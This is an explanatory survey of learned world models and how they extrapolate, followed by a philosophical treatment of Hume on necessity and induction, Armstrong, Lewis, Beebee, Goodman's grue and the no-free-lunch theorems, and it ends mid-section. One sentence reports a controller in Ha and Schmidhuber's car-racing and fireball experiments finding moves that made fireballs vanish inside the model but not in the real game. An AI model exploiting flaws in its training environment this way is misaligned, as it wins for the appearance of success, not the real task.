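# Structural assumptions and extrapolation in learned world models

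## What is a learned world model, and when does it extrapolate?

A learned world model predicts the next state or observation of an environment, often given an action. It learns these predictions from recorded examples of how the environment changed. Engineers use world models to compare a robot's possible movements before it makes one, to train game-playing agents without running the game, and to generate video scenes that a user can steer.

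The idea of a world model is older than the present technology. Psychologists proposed that people reason with small-scale mental models of their surroundings, and control engineers have long used hand-written equations to predict how machines behave. In 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber described a neural version, in which a controller had an extra module that predicted future inputs from earlier inputs and actions. The term is now used more widely. In their survey *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) distinguish a narrow sense, in which a world model predicts the next state and the reward, from a broad sense, in which it is a general simulator that supports reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. Both senses include prediction, which is the part that experiments can check.

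The state s is the information about the present that suffices to predict what comes next, and a is the action. A transition function f gives the next state, s′ = f(s, a). Where chance plays a part, the model gives a probability distribution over s′ instead. An observation, such as a camera image, usually reveals only part of the state. One photograph of a thrown ball shows its position but not its speed, while two taken in quick succession give both. A model that works from images therefore has to assemble the state from a history of observations, and the systems below differ largely in how they do this.

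### Three kinds of world model

Latent models compress each observation into a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, and predict the next vector instead of the next image. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) popularized this design in *World Models*. For a car-racing game, they recorded 10,000 episodes of random driving. One network compressed each frame to 32 numbers, and another predicted the distribution of the next 32 from the current ones, the action and a memory of the past. A controller with only 867 parameters then chose the actions and scored 906 on average, above the 900 needed to count the game as solved. In a second game, where the player dodges fireballs, they trained the controller entirely on the model's predictions. It then survived for about 1,100 time steps in the real game, against a target of 750. In early versions, the controller had found movements that made fireballs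 vanish in the model but not in the game. Ha and Schmidhuber attributed such failures to states away from the training distribution, where the model's predictions were wrong.

The Dreamer systems developed this approach. The latest, Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*), learned the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, and its agent practised only inside the model. The agent reached diamonds, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes, in 0.7% of its hour-long episodes. *LaLa-World* (Heo, Han and Yun, 2026) presents a latent model that takes its actions as phrases in ordinary language. In a matched comparison with a video-generating model, it planned about equally well and 13.9 times faster. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that latent prediction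 is more efficient because it uses no capacity on texture. However, comparing latent vectors can miss details that the task needs.

Transformers trained on sequences are the second kind. A transformer is a neural network that predicts the next element of a sequence from the earlier ones, and it learns how much weight to give each of them. The elements can be words, game moves, or alternating states and actions. In *Understanding World or Predicting Future*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) count large language models as candidates for world models for this reason. Such a network has no separate variable for the state. In *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the design "stateless" because the whole history of observations stands in for s. Whether the network still computes something like a state internally is an empirical question.

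Video generators predict video frames. The current example is Google DeepMind's Genie 4, which produces a scene that the user explores and alters by typing. According to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*, a scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as with Genie 3. Text prompts make these systems harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues point out that a generated apple may fall because of the dynamics the model has learned or only because the prompt mentioned falling. Video generators also overlap with latent models. Dreamer 4, which predicts compressed video frames, belongs equally to both categories.

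### What next-step training leaves open

All three kinds learn mainly by next-step prediction. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ so that the prediction f_θ(s, a) comes close to the recorded s′. The most straightforward version, according to Ding and colleagues, minimises the average of ‖s′ − f_θ(s, a)‖², the squared distance between prediction and outcome.

That average runs over the training distribution, the probability distribution from which the examples come. The region of inputs to which this distribution gives positive probability is its support. Extrapolation is prediction for inputs outside the support, where the training objective does not constrain the function. If a function fits the examples perfectly, adding a second function that is zero throughout the support and arbitrary elsewhere gives a sum that fits equally well. Which of the two the learner selects depends on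 its inductive bias, its tendency to select some functions over others that fit the data equally well. This bias can come from the architecture, the training procedure or a constraint that an engineer imposed on purpose.

Suppose the recordings show balls with horizontal speeds between 1 and 4 metres per second, and the model must predict how far a ball travels sideways in a tenth of a second. One learner finds the most similar recorded throw and copies its displacement. Another fits a straight line. With dense recordings, both are almost exact within the recorded range of speeds. At 6 metres per second, the copying learner predicts 0.4 metres, the displacement of its fastest example, and the line predicts 0.6. The line is right because distance is proportional to speed without air resistance. With strong air resistance, the line would also be wrong, because its linear bias would no longer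 match the environment.

A planner usually needs predictions more than one step ahead. It gets them from a rollout, in which the model's own outputs become its next inputs. For example, f predicts s₂ from s₁, then s₃ from its predicted s₂. Because the model was trained on recorded inputs rather than its own predictions, small errors can accumulate and move a rollout outside the support, even if it started well inside.

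Fitting f is also different from learning the mechanism, which is the process that generates the data and determines what would happen under an intervention. An intervention is an outside change to one variable that leaves the other mechanisms as they were. On Earth, a falling ball gains 0.98 metres per second of downward speed every tenth of a second. A function that always adds 0.98 fits every recording made on Earth, but it has no variable for gravity, so it can't be used to predict how a ball falls on the Moon. A subtler case comes from the simulated videos in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024), where all balls have the same density, so size determines mass. A model that uses size in place of mass in the law of collisions will be right on every such video, but wrong when a solid ball is replaced with a hollow one.

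### Four tests with a thrown ball

Suppose the training recordings show small balls moving at 1 to 4 metres per second and large balls at 1 to 2, all on Earth. "Generalisation" can then refer to four quite different tests.

| Test | Example | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| New sample from the same range | Small ball at 2.73 m/s | Only this particular throw |
| New combination of familiar elements | Large ball at 3.5 m/s | The pairing of size and speed |
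| Value outside the range | Small ball at 6 m/s | The speed itself |
| Changed law | Small ball at 2.73 m/s on the Moon | Gravity: 1.6 m/s² instead of 9.8 |

Kang and colleagues ran versions of these three tests on video models. The models did very well on new samples, got progressively better on new combinations with more data, and did badly on values outside the training range. The experiments all held gravity constant, so none tested a changed law.

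Combinatorial generalisation is correct prediction for new combinations of elements that each occurred in training. The large ball at 3.5 metres per second is strictly outside the support, because that pair has probability zero, but its size and speed each occurred in training. Hafner and colleagues ran a test of this type on Dreamer 4 using Minecraft, which has a main world and two others, the Nether and the End, that look quite different. They trained the model on video from all three worlds but supplied the players' keyboard and mouse actions only for the main one. The model still predicted the effects of actions well in the other two, achieving 76% and 80% of the score of a model that had received all the actions, on two measures of image similarity. In an earlier trial, they had left out the Nether videos altogether, and the model generated the Nether's unfamiliar scenery poorly.

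A changed law raises a different difficulty, because the same input can then have two correct outputs. The small ball at 2.73 metres per second may be the same input on Earth and on the Moon, and no function of size and speed can give both answers. A failure then counts against the model only if the input contained some clue to the change. Two frames of video contain no such clue, but three do, at least in principle, because they show the acceleration, which is how much the speed changed from one interval to the next. Once gravity is part of the state, the Moon becomes a case of extrapolation, though an extreme one, because gravity is 9.8 in every training example. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) treats such points, which lie off the flat slice containing all the data, as a separate category, and leaves open whether a few examples just off the slice would be enough to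 help.

### When is a point outside the data?

Researchers can't directly observe the support of the distribution. They have only a finite set of examples, and a common stand-in for "inside the data" is the convex hull of those examples, the smallest convex region that contains them. For points on a plane, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. In general, it is the set of all weighted averages of the examples, with nonnegative weights that sum to one.

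The hull and the support can differ even when the input is a single number. If the training speeds run from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4, a throw at 2.5 is inside the hull but outside the support. If they can fall anywhere from 1 to 4 but the fastest recorded throw was 3.97, a throw at 3.99 is inside the support but outside the hull. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that estimation is difficult even inside the support where examples are few, so what counts as extreme depends on the sample.

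In high dimensions the disagreement becomes nearly total. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, defined extrapolation as prediction outside the hull and argued that above about 100 dimensions practically every new point qualifies. A point lies outside the hull if it goes further than every example in even one direction, and high-dimensional spaces have many directions. They cite a theorem for points spread uniformly through a ball of d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull of N examples tends to 1 if N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is smaller. At d = 100 that threshold is roughly 11 trillion examples, though this figure only indicates the scale because the theorem concerns the limit of large d.

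The same is true of real images. Balestriero and colleagues used a trained network's internal representations of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, to check what share of test images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share was 90% with 10 randomly chosen coordinates, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. New points can fall outside the hull just as often when the data lie on a single curve, if that curve winds through many dimensions.

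The argument refutes the assumption that networks do well on new images because those images lie between the old ones in this geometrical sense. It does not show that networks cope with unfamiliar cases, because the test images came from the same collections as the training images. They were like new throws of the ball from the same range, and success on those does not imply success at 6 metres per second, let alone on the Moon.

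Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that test data can lie inside the hull when represented in better coordinates. He used a second network to compress the 128 numbers in the last hidden layer of small image classifiers. Eight numbers, sometimes four, preserved the classifiers' accuracy, and in that compressed space most test images lay inside the hull. With 16 numbers, about half did, so he could compare images inside the hull with those outside it. Distance to the nearest training example predicted errors better than whether an image lay inside the hull, with some exceptions among the weakest classifiers. Because he tested only image classifiers, the result is only suggestive for world models.

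The two findings are compatible because a convex hull depends on the coordinates. For example, when a camera records the positions of a thrown ball in two dimensions, any other point on the ball's arc lies outside the convex hull of the recorded points, because the arc is curved. If each point is instead described by the time since the throw, a new point that falls between two recorded times lies inside the hull. In contrast, a point inside the support stays inside it under any continuous, reversible change of coordinates.

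So we can infer little about how hard a prediction is from the fact that its input lies outside the hull. A video frame may be outside only because one background pixel is brighter than in any recording, which doesn't affect how the ball falls, whereas a speed of 6 metres per second is outside in a variable that does. Difficulty also depends on the distance from the data and on how the true function behaves beyond them. If the function's rate of change there stays within the limits seen inside the data, a statistician can calculate upper and lower bounds on its values, and these bounds widen with distance. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves a stronger result for certain very smooth functions in high dimensions: the error can shrink at the same order on suitable regions outside the support as within it, even when every test point lies outside. In low dimensions the same functions allow faster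 convergence, but extrapolation becomes exponentially unstable. The proof assumes that the true function is this smooth, which no finite set of recordings can establish.

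## Can observed sequences show that one event must follow another?

Two events have a necessary connection if one must follow the other, rather than merely always doing so. Someone who drops a thousand stones sees them all fall, but it is less clear whether that person also learns that the stones had to fall, or that the next one will. Philosophers still discuss this question largely in terms that the Scottish philosopher David Hume set out in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and again in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748).

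Hume had two arguments that are easy to confuse. The first is about where people get the idea of necessity. The second is about prediction, and Hume meant it to hold even if every cause does have a power to produce its effect.

### Where the idea of necessity comes from

Hume held that every simple idea copies an impression, something a person has perceived or felt. So in *Of the idea of necessary connexion*, he tried to find out what people mean by necessity by looking for the impression behind the idea. He found none in any single case of cause and effect. When one billiard ball strikes another, an observer sees the balls touch and the second move after the first arrives, but sees nothing further that makes it move.

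Hume's *Enquiry* adds a test of whether people can perceive a cause's power. If they could, Hume wrote in *Of the Idea of Necessary Connexion*, they could foresee the effect without any experience of it. They plainly can't. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, Hume gave the example of two smooth slabs of marble. Nobody could tell by looking at them that they slide over each other easily but take great force to pull straight apart.

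Hume argued that we don't perceive power in our own will either, though we appear to feel it when we raise an arm. Only experience teaches people which parts of the body they can move. A man who has just lost the use of his arm is as conscious of power as before when he tries to move it, so what he feels can't be the power itself. The will also acts first on nerves and muscles that most people know nothing about.

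Repetition adds nothing to the objects either. Today's collision is a separate event from one that happened a year ago, and neither affects the other. Repetition does change the observer, who after enough collisions expects the second ball to move as soon as the first approaches. Hume concluded that this habit of expectation is the missing impression, and that people project it onto the balls. He therefore gave two definitions of a cause. In the first, a cause is an object that comes just before another, where every object similar to the first comes just before one similar to the second. In the second definition, a cause is an object whose appearance leads the mind to think of the object that usually follows it. A regularity that nobody has noticed fits only the first definition.

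In the *Enquiry*, Hume restated his definition of cause by regularity as if it meant that, without the first object, the second would never have existed. The two claims are not equivalent, because a falling barometer regularly precedes a storm that would have come without the barometer. A record of sequences does not by itself show whether the storm would still come if someone intervened and removed the barometer.

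How much the argument proves depends on the principle that ideas copy impressions. Physicists have an idea of electrons, which no one has perceived, because they can describe what electrons do. A philosopher could try to describe necessity in the same way, as whatever makes events regular. Nobody would perceive necessity even then, but Hume could no longer conclude that the word means nothing when people apply it to objects. He came close to granting this when he wrote that objects may well have qualities "with which we are utterly unacquainted", and that it would matter little if people called those qualities powers.

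### Why past cases do not prove the next one

Bread has nourished people so far, but concluding that the next loaf will too requires assuming that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Philosophers call this assumption the uniformity principle. In *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, Hume asked what could support it and found only two candidates, pure reasoning and experience. Pure reasoning can't support it, because it proves only what can't be denied without contradiction, and a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. For example, Hume imagined something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow, but tastes of salt or feels like fire. Experience can't support it either. Past cases have resembled earlier ones, but anyone who infers that future cases will too is already assuming the principle.

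In *The Problem of Induction*, Henderson sets out Hume's argument premise by premise and separates two conclusions. The weaker is that no chain of reasoning leads from the observed cases to the next one. The stronger is that inferring the next case from the observed ones is unjustified, which also requires the premise that an inference without such a chain has no justification. Some recent commentators think Hume drew only the weaker conclusion. He believed people would go on making the inference out of habit, and wrote that only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience.

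Hume argued in 1739 that we cannot show that the next loaf of bread will nourish us by appealing to a power to nourish in earlier loaves. He granted for the sake of argument that the earlier loaves had this power, and asked why the same colour and texture should go with the same power next time. We know from experience at most that those loaves had it when people ate them. Similar objects may always have had similar powers, but this is another fact about the past, and the same question applies to it. Two centuries later, philosophers revived the appeal to powers in a more careful form.

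The *Enquiry* also gives a weaker supporting argument. Hume thought that if the inference came from reason, one case would justify it as well as a hundred exactly similar cases, yet people wait until they have seen many. But a hundred cases can count against explanations that fit a single case. For example, a coin that lands heads a hundred times in a row is almost certainly not fair, though a fair coin could easily land heads once.

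The uniformity principle is also vague. Nature is not uniform in every respect, so the principle has to specify which resemblances matter. Nelson Goodman made this difficulty precise in the twentieth century.

### Did Hume deny necessity or only our knowledge of it?

In *The secret connexion*, Galen Strawson argued that Hume assumed there is more to causation than regular succession, and claimed only that regularity is all we can ever know of it. For a long time, most readers had taken Hume to believe that causation in nature is nothing but regular succession. Some passages in the *Enquiry* fit Strawson's reading. For example, Hume wrote that nature "conceals from us those powers and principles" on which the influence of objects depends, which implies that they exist.

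There is strong evidence on the other side. Hume described necessity as "something, that exists in the mind, not in objects". In a footnote to the paragraph about concealed powers, he warned that he was using the word "power" "in a loose and popular sense".

Millican (2024) traces the appeal of the realist reading to a long-standing tension in the traditional one. The traditional reading treats causes as regularities, which exist whether or not anyone is watching, but treats necessity as a habit of expectation, which needs an observer. John Wright's 1983 book began a movement, later known as the "New Hume", that claimed to remove this tension. In *Hume, causal realism, and causal science* (2009), Millican argued that none of the standard arguments for the New Hume has much force, and that the most serious evidence against it is the way Hume applied his analysis of causation. *Hume on Causation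 and Causal Powers* (2021) describes an intermediate, "quasi-realist" reading, in which causal judgements can be true or false although the world contains no causal powers beyond the events themselves.

The footnote is hard to reconcile with Strawson's reading, and the remark about unknown qualities is hard to reconcile with the view that Hume proved there are none. But on all these readings, Hume thought that sequences do not reveal necessity. The readings differ over whether something unobserved might lie behind the sequences, and later defenders of necessity have tried to infer that something does.

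### Kant's reply

Immanuel Kant agreed with Hume that nobody can extract necessity from a series of perceptions. Hume had looked in experience for the source of the concept of cause. As Henderson explains, Kant reversed this dependence by arguing that people could not have experience at all without the concept. If so, they can know in advance that it applies to whatever they will experience. Kant called such knowledge, which Hume's dilemma had excluded, synthetic a priori, meaning that it is informative about the world but does not rest on observation.

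Kant made the argument about causes in the Second Analogy, a chapter of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). Perceptions always come one after another, even when the thing perceived does not change. Someone looking at a house may see either the roof or the ground floor first, but someone watching a ship drift downstream has to see it upstream first. Kant argued that we can treat the order of the ship's positions as an order in the world, and not merely in our viewing, only if we think of a rule as fixing it. He concluded that every event we can experience must follow from something earlier according to a rule.

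Kant's argument seems to have a gap. If the ship drifted downstream, the observer had to see its positions in that order, but it does not follow that the ship had to drift downstream. The observer would have seen the same order if the ship had moved by chance. Some of Kant's defenders reply that without causal rules we could not tell which of two states came first.

Even if the argument succeeded, it would support few predictions. It would show that some rule connects each event with an earlier one, but not which rule. We would still need observation to learn whether bread nourishes, and the rule could include an exception at some future time. The argument also concerns the conditions under which we can have experience, and doesn't establish that those conditions will continue.

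### Laws that govern and laws that summarise

Most modern defenders of necessity posit it to explain observed regularities, rather than claiming to see it or trying to prove it in Kant's way. *Necessary Connections and the Problem of Induction* (Beebee, 2011) sets out the best-known theory of this kind, which David Armstrong developed in 1983 and which is close to proposals that Fred Dretske and Michael Tooley published in 1977. The theory relies on universals, which are properties, such as mass or charge, that many things can share. For Armstrong, "it is a law that all Fs are Gs" means that the universals F and G stand in a relation N, for necessitation. He wrote this as N(F, G) and held that it guarantees that every F is a G. The relation is contingent, however, so in some possible worlds N does not connect F and G.

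The theory separates laws from accidents. Perhaps no lump of gold in the universe is ever more than a mile across. If so, that is an accident, since nothing prevents a larger one. No lump of uranium-235 is ever that large either, but this is not an accident, because a chain reaction would destroy the lump long before it reached that size. Armstrong could say that necessitation explains the second regularity but not the first.

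In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), Bas van Fraassen posed two problems for theories of this kind. The identification problem is to say which relation N is. The inference problem is to show why N(F, G) should imply that all Fs are Gs. It is hard to solve both at once. Armstrong could define N as whatever relation ensures that Fs are Gs, which would make the implication trivial, but he would not have shown that any such relation exists. If he identifies N independently, it is not obvious why a relation between two properties should control what happens to particular things. David Lewis similarly objected that calling the relation "necessitation" does not show that it necessitates anything.

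Armstrong later answered that N is causation itself, which we know from single cases, such as when we feel something press against the body. Hume had already considered a similar suggestion about the effort we feel when we push against a resisting object. He replied that this feeling has no known connection with any event, and that only experience tells us what will follow it. Armstrong's answer therefore works only for someone who already rejects Hume's account of single cases.

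Brian Ellis avoids the inference problem by placing necessity in things themselves. On his view, as Beebee describes it, electrons by nature have a disposition, or power, to repel each other. A particle without this disposition would not be an electron, so no separate relation has to make electrons behave as they do. The difficulty returns when we ask whether the next particle is an electron.

Lewis explained laws without necessary connections. Many true deductive systems could organise the complete history of the world, including its future. Some are simple but imply very little, while others imply nearly everything but are hardly shorter than the history itself. For Lewis, the laws are the regularities that follow from the system with the best balance of simplicity and strength. The regularity about uranium follows from physical principles that imply a great deal else, whereas the one about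 gold would have to be added as a separate axiom.

One objection is that a system's simplicity depends on its vocabulary. One could invent a predicate F that applies to everything in the actual world and to nothing in any other possible world. The single sentence "everything is F" would then be an extremely short system and as strong as possible. Lewis excluded such predicates by requiring that the basic vocabulary refer only to natural properties, those that mark real similarities between things. His account therefore depends on a distinction between natural and other properties, which the history of events does not supply.

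### Twenty heads in a row

The strongest argument for necessity seems to be that it would explain the observations. Suppose 20 Fs in a row have been Gs. If each outcome were like a fair coin toss, the probability of this run would be (1/2)²⁰, about one in a million. If F necessitates G, the probability is 1. The evidence therefore favours necessity over the fair-coin hypothesis by a factor of about a million.

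But philosophers who deny necessary connections, usually called Humeans, can reject the hypothesis of a fair coin without accepting necessity. If logic is the only limit on what can happen, 20 outcomes can form 2²⁰ different sequences, and in only one of them is every F a G. Giving all the sequences equal weight again makes the probability of that one about one in a million. It also makes the probability that the twenty-first F is a G exactly one half, however many Gs came before, because every sequence of 20 can continue in two equally weighted ways, one with a G and one without. Fisk's *Are There Necessary Connections in Nature?* argues along these lines that, if logic alone restricts the possible worlds, it is unreasonable to claim that observed connections will continue.

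The argument's weak point is that it weights all histories equally, which denying necessity does not require. A Humean who gives more weight to orderly histories can expect the next F to be a G. The necessitarian may fairly object that this preference for order is unexplained, but the objection is about where the weights come from, and the necessitarian needs weights too.

Beebee points out that Humeans can also explain most regularities in the ordinary way, by fitting them into more general ones. For example, emus don't fly because a bird of their size and weight would need different wings, and this explanation doesn't mention necessity. So the dispute is about fundamental regularities, which don't fit into anything more general.

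Armstrong used the explanation to answer Hume's problem about prediction. He proposed that we infer N(F, G) from the observed cases, because it explains them best, and then deduce that the next F will be a G. He denied that a Humean could reason this way. If a law is just a regularity, "all Fs are Gs" amounts to "all observed Fs are Gs, and all unobserved Fs are Gs". The fact about observed Fs can't explain itself, and the fact about unobserved Fs doesn't explain it either. This objection is stronger against the simplest regularity theory than against Lewis's, in which a law belongs to a system that unifies many other facts. But Lewis's laws also partly consist of the facts they are supposed to explain.

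### A necessity that has held so far

Beebee accepts, for the sake of argument, Armstrong's claims that necessity is the best explanation of a regularity that holds at all times and that it is rational to infer the best explanation. But we have observed only that Fs have been Gs so far, and a necessary connection between F and G that has held so far is enough to explain this. That explanation implies nothing about the next F. Concluding that the connection is timeless requires an inference from past to future, which is the kind of inference Armstrong was trying to justify.

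Beebee argues that a necessary connection could be temporary. On Armstrong's own theory, it is contingent that N relates F and G, so she finds it hard to see why N could not stop relating them. She imagines a God who glues the two universals together for a few billion years and then removes the glue. If someone insists that real necessity must be permanent, she is happy to use another word for a connection that guarantees Gs only until a certain date. Armstrong himself allowed for "cosmic epochs" with different laws.

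Another objection is that a timeless law is simpler than one that lapses, because a law that lapses has to do so at some particular time. Beebee answers that her explanation leaves open when, or whether, the connection will lapse, just as "all the balls in the bag are red" explains why you drew a red one without specifying each ball's shade. John Foster objected that a law restricted to some period would be inherently more puzzling than a permanent one. Beebee thinks this puzzlement merely reflects our expectation that things will go on as before, which is what the sceptic wants us to justify.

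Her comparison is slightly odd, though. If F and G are connected at all times, they have been connected so far, so the timeless hypothesis implies the explanation that she sets against it. The two are therefore not rivals. A proper rival would be a connection that lapses after the twentieth case. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, shows how the record bears on that choice. Let T be the timeless law, L the law that lapses after case 20, and E the record of 20 Gs:

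P(T | E) / P(L | E) = [P(T) / P(L)] × [P(E | T) / P(E | L)].

Both laws give the record probability 1, so the last ratio is 1. The observations that counted a million to one against the coin therefore don't change the odds between T and L.

Those odds depend entirely on the probabilities a person assigned beforehand. Suppose Anna gives T a probability of 50% and divides the other 50% equally among 1,000 temporary laws. The first lapses after case 1, the second after case 2, and so on up to case 1,000. Once a law lapses, outcomes are fair coin tosses. After seeing 20 Gs, Anna correctly calculates a 99.95% probability that case 21 will be a G. For case 1,001, when every temporary law would have lapsed, her probability is about 75%. Ben also gives T 50%, but puts the other 50% on L. After seeing the same 20 Gs, he correctly calculates a probability of 75% for case 21.

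Most people would find Ben's starting point arbitrary, because he has singled out the present from many other moments for no reason. Foster's objection is quite convincing as a criticism of Ben, but it doesn't show that Anna's starting point follows from the 20 cases. Anna's confidence also weakens as the predictions reach further ahead.

*On Induction* (2013) argues that timeless necessity explains the record better than time-limited necessity does, and that Armstrong's solution would still work even if the two explanations were equally good. *Induction and Natural Necessities* (Psillos, 2017) replies that a necessity with a "best before" date is no worse as an explanation. *Necessarily the old riddle* also accepts Beebee's objection and applies it to Ellis as well as Armstrong.

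Tyler Hildebrand has defended the step that Beebee attacks. He argues from the metaphysics of laws and properties that the best theory of necessary connections does imply uniformity at all times. One consideration of this kind is that fundamental properties such as charge involve no dates. If laws relate only such properties, there is no property of "having charge before 2030" for a temporary law to relate. This would give Anna a principled reason to favour T over each temporary law. It less clearly excludes Beebee's simplest case, in which the properties stay the same and N stops relating them. It also would not convince a sceptic, who can ask why we should believe that properties of this kind will go on being the ones that matter.

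Ellis seems better placed, because on his theory an electron can't stop behaving like an electron. Beebee replies that nature might stop containing electrons. Tomorrow's particles could resemble today's in every way that people have checked but belong to another kind, with different powers. Things that look alike do sometimes belong to different kinds. The name "jade", for example, covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look alike but differ in chemical composition. Hume raised nearly the same problem when he asked whether the next loaf has the same power as the last ones.

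### What each side can claim about the next case

A necessitarian who believes that F necessitates G at all times can deduce that the next F will be a G, and can add that this will be no coincidence. A follower of Lewis who believes that "all Fs are Gs" is a law can also deduce that the next F will be a G, because a law in Lewis's sense is true of every case, including future ones. Beebee calls it a double standard to say that only one of them has a reason for the prediction. Both hold beliefs about unobserved cases that they cannot derive from observed cases without a further assumption.

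Necessitarians can still claim that a timeless law, if one exists, explains the order in the world, which on Lewis's view has no deeper explanation. Someone who finds order without an explanation implausible may reasonably give more weight to necessity before looking at any record. But Humeans can give the same weight directly to orderly histories, and will then make the same predictions.

Hume's sceptical argument gives no reason to expect the next stone to rise, or even to put the probability of its falling at one half, because assigning equal probabilities is also an assumption. Hume did not recommend that anyone stop predicting. He wrote that as an agent he was "quite satisfied in the point", but as a philosopher wanted to know what the inference rests on.

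## Why must every learner assume something about unseen cases?

Hume's uniformity principle, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, yields no prediction until someone specifies which resemblances matter. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that observations alone can't determine which ones matter. Computer scientists later proved related results about learning algorithms.

### Green emeralds and grue emeralds

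Suppose gemologists have examined many emeralds before some time t, and all of them were green. They will predict that the next one is green too. Goodman introduced a competing predicate, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and examined before t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined before t is therefore both green and grue, so the observations seem to support "all emeralds are grue" just as well as they support "all emeralds are green". But an emerald first examined after t is grue only if it is blue, so the two hypotheses give incompatible predictions about it. The grue hypothesis requires emeralds not examined before t to be blue, but it doesn't require any emerald to change colour.

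Waiting until t has passed doesn't solve the problem. A single green emerald would then refute this grue hypothesis, but infinitely many others have later dates.

Whether the definition of "grue" mentions a time depends on which words are taken as basic, so the mention of a time is not a reason to reject it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) sets out Goodman's argument for this, which uses a second predicate, "bleen". A thing is bleen if it is examined before t and is blue, or if it is not examined before t and is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define "green" as "examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen", and this definition mentions a time. Because the two languages are symmetrical, no rule about the form of definitions can tell the good predicates from the bad ones.

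The same thing happens with numbers. The thrown ball's recorded speeds v range from 1 to 4 metres per second, and the recordings fit the law that it travels 0.1v metres in a tenth of a second. We can also define a quantity q that equals v up to 4 and 2v − 4 above that. The law that the ball travels 0.1q metres in a tenth of a second fits every recording equally well, but at 6 metres per second it predicts 0.8 metres instead of 0.6. This second law looks contrived when we write it in terms of v, because it needs a special clause for speeds above 4, but the ordinary law needs such a clause when we write it in terms of q.

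### Entrenched predicates and natural properties

Goodman's own solution was to favor "green" over "grue" because people have used it in far more past predictions. He called such predicates better entrenched. When two hypotheses have the same record, the one with the better entrenched predicates overrides the other. A hypothesis is "projectible", or fit for making predictions, if it has supporting cases, no counterexamples and some cases still to examine, and if every hypothesis that conflicts with it is overridden.

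This describes what people do quite well, but it gives no reason to expect that people who predict green will be right, and Goodman did not try to give one. He thought that we justify even the rules of logic only by adjusting them until they agree with the inferences we accept, and that nobody can demand more of induction.

Critics have also attacked entrenchment as a description. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (2022) argues that it does not adequately solve the riddle. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, argues that it is no easier to establish which predicates are entrenched than which classes are natural. The record of how people have used the word "green" covers only things examined before t, so it also fits the hypothesis that the word has always meant grue. Besides, an untrained neural network has made no predictions, so entrenchment could affect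 it only through the people who choose its inputs and design.

Other philosophers reply that green things really resemble one another, whereas a green emerald and a blue one don't share a colour merely because both are grue. Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, lists three possible complaints against "grue": it refers to a time, it is defined from other predicates, and it is unnatural. Lewis relied on the same distinction between natural and unnatural properties in his account of laws. If this distinction is correct, it could explain why predictions with "green" succeed, but someone still has to find out which properties are natural. Physicists prefer v to q because v appears in many other successful laws. But they have tested those laws only over some range, and could rewrite each of them with a quantity that starts to differ from v just beyond that range.

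### Four inputs and sixteen functions

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer developed in the early 1990s, compares whole learning rules rather than hypotheses, as Goodman did. Suppose a learner must predict whether a thrown ball will knock over a bottle. The ball is small or large and the throw is slow or fast, so there are four possible inputs. A function assigns "yes" or "no" to each input, so there are 2⁴ = 16 functions. If the learner has seen three of the inputs and the bottle stayed up every time, only two of the 16 functions fit what it has seen.

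| Ball and throw | Observed | If the bottle never falls | If only large, fast balls topple it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, slow | No | No | No |
| Small, fast | No | No | No |
| Large, slow | No | No | No |
| Large, fast | Not yet seen | No | Yes |

Whether a rule predicts "yes" or "no" for the fourth input, it is right about one completion and wrong about the other. Its average error is therefore one half, the same as random guessing. This holds for each of the eight sets of labels that the learner might have seen, so every rule also averages one half over all 16 functions.

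Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give the general version. Let D be a learning situation, meaning a probability distribution over inputs and their labels, and let a rule A choose a function after seeing a sample S of n examples. There are two possible labels and more than n possible inputs. Let L(A, S, D) be the probability that the chosen function mislabels an input from outside the sample. Then, for every rule A,

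average of L(A, S, D) over all D and S = 1/2,

where the average gives equal weight to all learning situations D.

A similar result holds for sequences. Sterkenburg and Grünwald imagine someone who predicts each morning whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty, based only on previous days. Over three days there are 8 possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Each rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in another three, and three errors in the last. This holds for both the rule that expects more of the same and the rule that always expects a change.

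Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Engineers often use cross-validation, choosing the model that best predicts held-back data, but on Wolpert's view this has no more formal justification than choosing the model that predicts it worst. Lauc (2020) argues in *Machine Learning and the Philosophical Problems of Induction* that the no-free-lunch theorems formalise Goodman's riddle. Both depend on the fact that the observations can continue in incompatible ways, but Wolpert's conclusion also depends on averaging over those continuations, which Goodman did not do.

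### What the equal weights assume

Giving all 16 functions the same weight is equivalent to tossing a fair coin for each of the four labels, so the first three throws would give no information about the fourth. The same weighting kept the probability of another G at one half after 20 Gs in a row. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who concluded that the uniform distribution defines a random universe in which learning is impossible. All learning rules therefore do equally well there.

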